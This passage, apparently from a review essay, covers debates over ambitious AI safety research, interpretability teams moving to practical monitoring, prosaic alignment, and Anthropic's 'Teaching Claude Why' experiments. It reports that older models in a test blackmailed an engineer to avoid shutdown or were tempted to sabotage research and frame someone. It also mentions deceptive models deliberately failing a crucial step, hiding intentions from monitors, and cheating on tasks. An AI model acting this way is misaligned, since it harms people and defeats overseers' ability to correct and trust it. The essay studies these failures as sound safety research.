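If the central problems get too little attention, one response is to ask researchers to be more ambitious. In a May 2026 LessWrong post, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wished that the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and thanked people who had taken risks on projects that failed (Braun, 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). According to Braun, jobs and funding discourage ambition. Ambitious proposals seldom have short-term milestones, so funders find them hard to judge, and some people who work on them could earn perhaps ten times as much at an AI company.

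Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". The people who worked on it could have done something else, and he thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had done its theoretical work, but could not think of any ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement. Braun still thought that some interpretability research had been worth the risk, as had work on theories of deep learning and of intelligent agents.

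Shlegeris's complaint depends on what those people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. But they were a large group for such a small field. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead.

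The claim that funders discourage ambitious work is weaker than it was. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving replied to Braun that the foundation had granted around $40 million in a year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 160 of them, or just over a quarter of McAleese's 2025 count. Nadeau did not think this settled whether funders discourage ambitious work, but they clearly fund some of it.

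Jacob Pfau replied that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and in that case should not be much more ambitious. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, as long as researchers know why they are doing the work. Richard Ngo, who wants a new theory of intelligent agents, warned that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting results that they can't yet see how to extend.

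### Interpretability changes course

The two leading company teams in interpretability have both moved away from the ambitious version of the field. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped concentrating on reverse-engineering and would try to solve practical safety problems directly. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier described the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

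The old aim was to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together to produce its behaviour. This has proved difficult, and translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also has more urgent work than it used to. When a model attacks a real computer system, someone has to find out what it was "thinking", which its written reasoning may not show.

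Wentworth could cite this as an example of the streetlight effect. Interpretability was the area that seemed plausibly on track given enough time, and two companies have now moved their teams to work with quicker results. Shlegeris could answer that the teams tried the ambitious goal for years and would have done better to switch sooner.

Shlegeris's reading fits the evidence somewhat better. Full explanation was a popular, well-funded goal, so its difficulty didn't stop people from working on it. They found it harder than they had hoped, but they also found something related that was useful. The original goal is no less important, because researchers may still need the deeper understanding if a future model can hide its intentions from the new monitors. Perhaps partly for this reason, Lindsey's team has continued some basic research on how models think and generalise.

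### Safe enough to help with the rest

Another defence of easy work accepts much of Wentworth's complaint. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that current methods will carry over to an AI that has improved itself into a superintelligence. Halberstadt still supports prosaic alignment, which means making today's kinds of systems behave well without first developing a new theory, because people have worked on theory for years without getting close to a solution, while AI aligned only by prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The next few generations of AI might also solve alignment, so present work only has to keep those systems safe, and honest enough that people can reasonably trust their solution after checking it.

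Small improvements could matter a great deal for this purpose. Halberstadt would welcome an increase in reliability from 90% to 99%. If an AI researcher has to get 100 steps right, and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 37% of the time. At 90% per step, it almost never does. However, this calculation assumes that failures are accidental, and a deceptive model could do 99 steps well and deliberately fail the one that matters.

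An alignment plan is also much harder to check than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A post in *leogao's Shortform* notes that progress in AI capabilities can't be measured perfectly either, since systems can do well on PhD-level tests without being as good as someone with a PhD. Halberstadt partly addresses the difficulty of checking alignment plans by asking theorists to break alignment into precise mathematical questions that AI could work on.

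Hubinger also wants AI to do most of the work on the hard problems, but gives several reasons for people to start now. The AIs doing this research must be trustworthy, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or whether the answers are good. If companies are racing each other, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end.

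In the comments on Halberstadt's post, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked whether the argument would still hold if prosaic methods were already superficial fixes that fail in unfamiliar situations. Halberstadt replied that it would not hold if all methods were equally bad, but that some are clearly better than others. Anthropic has tested this on its own models.

### Training on the test

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some older Anthropic models blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of preventing this. They measured the average rate of misaligned actions across this dilemma and two others, which tempted the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

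The obvious fix was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. A better version added a thoughtful explanation of why the AI behaved that way. Kutasov and colleagues also tried a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
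| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the models behaved differently in an automated audit of many other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit, and the model that had learned from advice did best. Anthropic saw something similar in its commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

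The obvious fix could therefore do harm. Once a model has trained on cases like the test, a good score is no longer much evidence about the rest of its behaviour, so developers lose a warning sign without removing much of the danger. This is a clear example of Wentworth's concern that easy gains can miss the real problem. The benchmark gains of automated alignment researchers raise a similar concern, and even Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes its audits as only a proxy for misalignment in the real world.

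Defenders of empirical work can also cite this result. Kutasov and colleagues discovered the weakness by experiment, then found a better method that used about a twenty-eighth as much text. At OpenAI's price for fine-tuning GPT-4o, training on the advice would cost $75. The quality of the text mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%. A careful newcomer could write and check good examples for a small open model.

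It is not entirely clear why the advice carried over. The larger set of similar dilemmas also included reasons, so reasons alone don't seem to be enough. The advice was also very unlike the test, which may have helped. In another experiment, training on other material unlike the test, documents about the constitution combined with stories about AI characters who behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later training with rewards.

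These results don't address the part of alignment that Hubinger considers hard. The experiments mostly used older, smaller models, and anyone reading a transcript can recognise blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues still call aligning superintelligent systems an unsolved problem. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations. The advice dataset shows that training can carry over to new situations, but Anthropic evidently can't rely on that happening.

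A newcomer can make the same comparison on a small scale. For example, they could train an open model to stop cheating on programming tasks, then check whether it also lies less about having finished a job, which the training didn't cover.
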